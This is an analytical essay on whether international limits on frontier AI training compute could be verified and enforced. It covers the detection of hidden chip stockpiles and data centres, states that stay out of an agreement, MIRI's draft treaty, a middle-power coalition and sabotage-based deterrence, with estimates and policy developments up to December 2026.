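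Comparing a hidden run with current frontier runs gives a rough idea of whether it would be dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. On current trends, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the largest runs have kept growing about fourfold a year, the long-run rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, they now use more than 10^27 FLOP. The smallest hidden stock of chips would take about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, while 500,000 chips would take about two months. Searchers therefore have plenty of time to find a small project but very little to find a large one, unless they notice it while its operators are still collecting chips.

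The AI Futures Project is less worried about a single run. In its scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal companies use about 100 million for research, 200 times as many. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project concludes that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This argument works only if legal AI keeps advancing. Under a freeze like the one MIRI proposes, a hidden project would take the lead as soon as it passed the frozen level.

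### Adding up weak signals

Optimists don't expect any single method to find a hidden project. They rely on the project leaving several kinds of evidence: missing chips, unexplained power use, unusual buildings, intercepted messages and people who talk. Suppose that each of these five channels has a 20% chance of exposing the project in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

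1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

so a project has a 67% chance of discovery within a year and about 96% within three.

But the channels are probably not independent. A government that disguises its power use well is likely to vet its staff well too, and one choice of site can hide a project from both satellites and power records. Suppose half of all projects are careless, with a 35% chance of exposure through each channel each year, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, but the overall chance of discovery falls to 55% in one year and 77% in three. Careful projects, which matter most, have a 46% chance of staying hidden for three years.

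Dependence between detection channels can also help the searchers, because analysts can use a missing shipment to decide where to point their satellites. This doesn't help if no channel provides a first lead.

More channels also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance per year of wrongly suggesting that an honest state has a hidden project, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five will do so in a given year. If one state in ten is cheating, only about a quarter of the states suspected in a given year will be guilty. An alarm is therefore a good reason to visit a site but a poor reason to impose sanctions. Without a right to visit, the parties could end up arguing over an alarm, as governments have over China's alleged nuclear test in 2020.

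People may be the best source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, and note that both have strong precedents. If a project employs 1,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

History suggests that even this may be too hopeful. Iraq's secret nuclear programme employed about 27,000 people. If one in a thousand had talked each year, that would have been about 27 people a year, yet inspectors missed the programme. Soviet whalers kept their real catch figures secret for decades, although whole crews knew them. Either far fewer than one person in a thousand talks each year, or the information often fails to reach anyone who believes it. An AI project might also need only a few hundred researchers, and the builders and electricians would not need to know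 what the chips are for.

Rewards, protection for families and private interviews abroad could all make insiders more likely to report a hidden project. The AI Futures Project's scenario also relies partly on reliable lie detectors, which have not been invented but would make a project far harder to hide.

### Many small sites

A cheat could also divide 500,000 H100s among 100 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to try something like this, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

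Spreading the chips out makes each site harder to find but gives searchers more to look for. If the chips are split evenly among 100 sites and searchers have a 2% chance per year of finding each one, they have an 87% chance per year of finding at least one. But a single site would hold only 1% of the chips, and the government could blame a rogue company and keep the other 99 sites running.

Training over such distances is still difficult because the sites must exchange model updates over slow links. The largest successful decentralised run so far has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, 0.1% is 10^24 FLOP, which is the draft treaty's cap. A state with well-connected sites of 5,000 chips should also be able to do better than volunteers on the internet.

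Phones and laptops are less of a concern. The same essay cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could secretly take over that many. The AI Futures Project would consider limits on consumer chips only if production seemed likely to double, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s.

### Research that needs few chips

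The most serious doubt about chip counts is that much AI research doesn't need many chips. In one early study that the MIRI team cites, about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and a similar share used less than 10^22 FLOP. Even perfect control of large computers might therefore prevent only about a third of new ideas.

Some people expect such research to defeat compute limits entirely. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small group is unlikely to succeed alone. Evidence from past progress favours the second view, since many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. But it can't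 rule out an exception, and a single exception might be enough to defeat the limits.

The draft treaty's restrictions on research are meant to fill this gap. The MIRI team would require developers to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP along with its code, so inspectors could check that the run used only approved methods. The team would also place auditors in companies that used to do AI research, much as each American nuclear power plant has at least two resident government inspectors.

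The number of people to watch may be small. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. One member of the team guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 stopped working on them. But watching researchers becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because a hidden copy of a capable model can replace some of the researchers a secret project lacks.

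The critics and the AI Futures Project also disagree about secrecy. Plan A calls for open research, but one critic would restrict publication and let only vetted researchers share new methods, mainly to slow progress. One Plan A author responded that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew an extremely efficient method, each could still run it in secret.

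Plan A lets legal computing grow while holding back new algorithms, so that a hidden project falls steadily further behind. The reason, one co-author wrote, is that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not. The approach helps only if the restrictions on algorithms work.

### Trial searches

Governments could test how well they can find hidden data centres by searching for ones whose locations a referee already knows. The referee would hold a list of real data centres, including some that a host government had tried to disguise, and give the searchers only the information they would have about a rival country. The results should show what share of the data centres the searchers found at each size, and how many factories they wrongly suspected.

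Comparing the lists of two teams that searched separately would also give a rough estimate of how many sites both had missed. Suppose one team finds 60 sites, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's sites, so it probably found about half of all sites, or 50 out of roughly 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 remain hidden. This estimate is too low if the same sites are hard for both teams to find, so the referee should compare it with the true number before anyone relies on it.

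Chip tracking is even easier to test. Inspectors could pick 3,000 serial numbers at random from factory records and require each owner to prove where the chip is with a signed reply that a sticker or dummy couldn't fake. If they located all 3,000, they could be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the recorded chips were missing. If they couldn't locate 90, about 3% would be missing, the same share that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China. The test would not cover chips that a factory never recorded, so inspectors would need to check the factories separately.

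Negotiators could use the results to decide what size of hidden project to plan for. If searchers reliably found sites above 10 megawatts but missed smaller ones, a single hidden site could hold about 7,000 H100s and perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Such a site could run for several years without defeating a cap meant to prevent runs of 10^27 FLOP, but it would defeat a cap meant to prevent runs of 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks.

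## Can a compute limit hold when some states never join?

A state that never joined the agreement would not breach it by training a forbidden model, so even if the parties found the data centre, they would still have to give that state a reason to stop. Trade restrictions did this for the ozone treaty. But a country that kept making CFCs did damage roughly in proportion to what it made, whereas a single outsider with enough chips could train the model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

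### How outsiders can undo a limit

The most obvious way for a non-member state to undermine a compute limit is to train its own models. MIRI also worries about less direct routes. A state with few chips can rent them from data centres in member countries. It can also hire away researchers. So few people are critical to frontier AI that hiring twenty of them could make a large difference. Companies in member states might also move forbidden research abroad, with or without their government's knowledge.

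Firms that comply could also lose business. They would pay for monitoring and sell ageing models while firms in non-member states sold newer ones. MIRI expects the complying firms to lobby their governments against the agreement. Member states also have to pay to monitor every state that stays out, which is hardest on small countries and on whoever joins first. A member that thought an outsider was close to superintelligence, and doubted that anyone could stop it, might leave the agreement and join the race.

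### How soon followers could catch up

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The first of these gaps now looks shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best closed models with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The gap also depends on the skill being measured. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

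If the leaders had stopped that day and Kimi's developers had kept up their pace, Kimi would have caught up in early March. In practice it would probably take longer. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is wider than the public one. Followers also learn from the leaders, for instance by training on their models' output. If followers had nothing new to copy and advanced only half as fast, a three-month gap would take six months to close. Nobody has measured how much they would slow down.

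### What MIRI's draft does about outsiders

The draft starts with the United States and China, which together form its Executive Council, and aims for nearly every other country to join. Its main measure against holdouts is to deny them chips. Parties could normally sell chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-parties. Sales of chipmaking machines would need American and Chinese approval even between parties, because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory could keep supplying chips to a country that later left the agreement.

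A rough calculation suggests that whether denial works depends on how many chips an outsider has and how fast its algorithms improve. At 40% of top speed, a state needs about 79,000 H100s to perform 10^27 FLOP in a year. An outsider with 10,000 would take eight years. MIRI adds that the outsider's chips would wear out, but better algorithms could more than make up for that. If a tenth of the chips failed each year while algorithms became three times as efficient annually, the remaining chips could match the yearly output of 79,000 chips today after just over two years. An isolated state with few chips and researchers would presumably improve its algorithms more slowly. If they became 1.3 times as efficient each year, reaching that output would take about 13 years.

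Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. The parties could ban these rentals later. Allowing them at first seems sensible, because an outsider that comes to depend on rented chips would lose access to them under a ban.

MIRI suggests protecting firms that comply by banning imports of AI services from non-parties. This would help those firms at home but not in other countries, where they would still face cheaper or better competitors. The ban also works poorly against open-weight models, since a customer can download one and run it locally. Once people have copies, the developer's government can't recall them, even if it later joins the agreement.

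MIRI would also reward membership. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing power for beneficial applications, and richer members would give poorer ones technical support and help with costs. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, poses a diplomatic problem because China claims it. The draft suggests copying the approach used for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

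The duty not to assist is meant to stop companies from moving forbidden work abroad. Parties would be barred from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying banned research anywhere. The duty would cover a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to evade the ban. It also wants former AI developers to be paid to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

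Challenge inspections would do much less about non-parties. A party would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but a non-party would have no such duty, and the Executive Council could only ask it for information. Even among parties, an inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so as drafted the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Both would still gather their own intelligence, which makes the veto less damaging but doesn't give inspectors access to the site.

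If an outsider continued its project, the parties could take *protective actions*. They would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A state taking such action would have to announce its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but the target has made no such promise. The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, which the target would certainly dispute.

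MIRI's *Summary* says that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but must assist or not impede reasonable measures by others. Some state would therefore have to volunteer to enforce it, which is hard to imagine if the outsider had nuclear weapons. The draft concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and the strikes on Iran are not much more encouraging.

The terms for leaving are unusually strict. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, and it would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. But a state that left in order to race would have little reason to give up its hardware first, and with 500,000 H100s it could finish a dangerous training run well within the notice period. The draft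 therefore mentions stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could confiscate the chips.

These measures would probably work well against a small state that has to buy its chips abroad, but they would work badly against the United States or China, so the draft needs both countries to join from the start.

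### Starting without the superpowers

Another proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, would begin without either of them. Middle powers are countries with some economic weight but little hope of winning an AI race. Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population, so the first to sign would not have to confront a superpower alone.

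Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, the penalties would rise from targeted sanctions to embargoes and then complete economic isolation. All members would act at once so that any retaliation was spread among them. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence against dangerous AI research. As membership grew, outsiders would lose more by staying out, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining.

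A simple model suggests that a coalition with 20% of world output is too small for the heavier penalties. Suppose each superpower produces a fifth of the world's output, and every country trades with others in proportion to those countries' output. If a coalition that produces another fifth stops trading with both superpowers, each superpower loses a quarter of its trade, but a small member loses 40%. The coalition needs about 32% of world output before a superpower loses a larger share of its trade than a small member.

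A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have leverage beyond its output, because it could cut off chipmaking machines, processors and memory. That would hurt an AI project far more than a general embargo of the same size. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

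Leicht, who attributes the proposal to the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, thinks it is honest about what would be necessary but politically impossible. It has "no off-ramps", and each member could gain a lot by defecting. In the model above, the first member to quit would get back 40% of its trade, and a superpower might reward it further. Heavy penalties for leaving would discourage defection but also make countries more reluctant to join. According to the proposal itself, even complete isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach.

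### Deterrence by sabotage

A third approach doesn't need any state to join. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect states to feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it. They therefore expect each state to threaten to sabotage the other's project, first by secretly interfering with training and later by attacking data centres. If both sides expect this, neither should race to build superintelligence.

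Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the main critics. Among them are Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, who point out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so the threat may not change its mind. Suppose success is worth *V* to the state, sabotage works with probability *q*, and a sabotaged state also suffers a further cost *C*. Carrying on pays when

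(1 − q) × V > q × C

If *C* is zero, a government gains by carrying on unless sabotage is certain to work. To deter it, *C* must be at least a ninth of *V* if sabotage works nine times in ten, and at least equal to *V* if sabotage works half the time. A government that thinks it could dominate the world puts *V* very high, while one that expects to lose control of the system puts it low or below zero and needs little deterring. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM works only if the important players already believe in it.

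MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that *q* is high. Developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a project's chips, training on the rest would take only about 12% longer. In war games, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept going at a slower pace. To threaten more than delay, a state would have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which would bring it closer to war.

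Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects are very vulnerable. They use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block their chip supply for months or years. Even a rival that carried on would have to spend money that could have gone into research on defences.

Critics and defenders of MAIM also disagree about what should trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger is an unmistakable attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help, and argue that the line can be somewhat vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has knocked out its power grid.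 But a company could hand over its research to AI gradually and in private, which would be much harder to notice than a national blackout.

That makes the project hard for a rival to watch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of MAIM acknowledge. MIRI adds that the supporters' solution is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need those inspections to know when a threat is justified. It would be easier to draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. MAIM would then come close to a compute limit enforced by threats.

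Supporters also say that the danger of war comes from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is partly right, since a state that fears a rival's superintelligence may attack even without a doctrine that calls for it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then use sabotage to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that nobody should rely on sabotage to enforce a limit.

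MAIM also conflicts with other ways of preventing war. Delaney notes that its supporters might want data centres in remote places with less than the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could disrupt them without killing many people. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience gives a rival less reason to strike first, but also makes a project outside a treaty harder to stop.

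### Restraint or advantage?

Some opponents think limiting AI rewards the wrong countries. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that arms controllers make a category error by treating AI as a weapon to count and cap, when it is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over inputs such as chips and industrial capacity. China is behind in hardware and the most capable models, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. On this view, an outsider would gain more if the leaders kept a limit faithfully.

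The argument is strong against a limit that China doesn't join or that nobody can check. It is weaker against one that binds China, because China would then have to slow down too. But even MIRI's draft lists the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks.

Export controls seem to offer a way around this problem. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the view of Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, who think the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if it also slows China's. But Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and others argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips, wasting a chance to keep it dependent on American computing.

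Both sides are mainly arguing about who will lead, but export controls can keep China behind the United States without keeping it below a dangerous threshold. Smugglers had brought in roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, which implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents in total. Working on a single job, those chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks. The United States had far more computing power, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to stop anyone from training a model with that much compute.

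Rhodium Group estimates how many times more computing the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce controls on sales, smuggling and renting strictly | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

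Strict enforcement makes a big difference in 2027. By 2030, its effect depends heavily on whether China can make its own chips, which American officials can't directly control. Renting narrows the gap, but the owner of a rented chip can see who is using it and cut them off. For a compute limit, that ability might matter more than adding a few multiples to the gap, provided the owner monitors the work.

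The American rule of November restricts renting by Chinese companies, but other firms can still run Chinese models on American chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick et al. (2026) count at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. China can't make enough advanced chips even for its own companies, so American hardware helps its models reach foreign customers. An import ban like MIRI's would therefore have to apply to American cloud companies too.

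The controls also depend on a government willing to enforce them. Rhodium Group cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and delayed sanctions on it for months after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November, after a scandal. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that using export controls unilaterally and coercively weakens the legitimacy of the international bodies that coordinate them. A treaty would need that legitimacy, because states outside it would have to believe that joining would end the restrictions.

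### Where governments and companies stood in December 2026

Governments have talked a good deal about controlling AI but have not agreed to limit computing. Worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda before President Trump met China's President Xi in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

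The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that mentioned this agreement.

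On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, but does not list a cap on computing.

Anthropic announced its own pause on the same day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by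 only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and other companies have not stopped.

| Step | Does it bind anyone? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | To no limit on AI | They can see whether talks take place |
| Shenzhen statements | No | No, they are too vague |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet | Independent checks are part of the proposal |
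| Anthropic's training delay | No, it can change its mind | Only with access to its computing records |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | No | Yes, the public would notice a release |
| American rule on renting chips | Yes, under American law | Partly, but sellers and buyers may hide the real user |

Only the American export rule has legal force, and it restricts other countries' access to chips without limiting what American companies do with theirs.

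### Testing whether outsiders would follow

Researchers could find out how much a pause by leading AI companies would slow their followers by comparing abilities the leaders release at once with abilities they keep private for several months. If followers match the released abilities in three months but take nine to match the private ones, a pause would slow them down a lot. If they take three months either way, a pause would achieve little unless the followers paused too. Researchers would have to compare abilities of similar difficulty, and companies would have to disclose when they first achieved each one.

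The United States could also test whether access to chips persuades countries to accept a limit. It could waive its new licence requirement for any of the five affected countries, such as Malaysia or Brazil, that lets inspectors check where the chips are and how they are used. If most accepted, MIRI's offer to new members would look much more credible. If they turned to Chinese suppliers instead, denying chips would work only with China's help.

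Finally, the parties could publish a yearly estimate of how many chips each holdout has and how long those chips would take to train a dangerous model with the best known algorithms. China's chips could already do it in about two weeks, so a cap meant to prevent runs of 10^27 FLOP can't hold unless China joins. For smaller holdouts, the estimate would show how many years the parties had left to get them to join.
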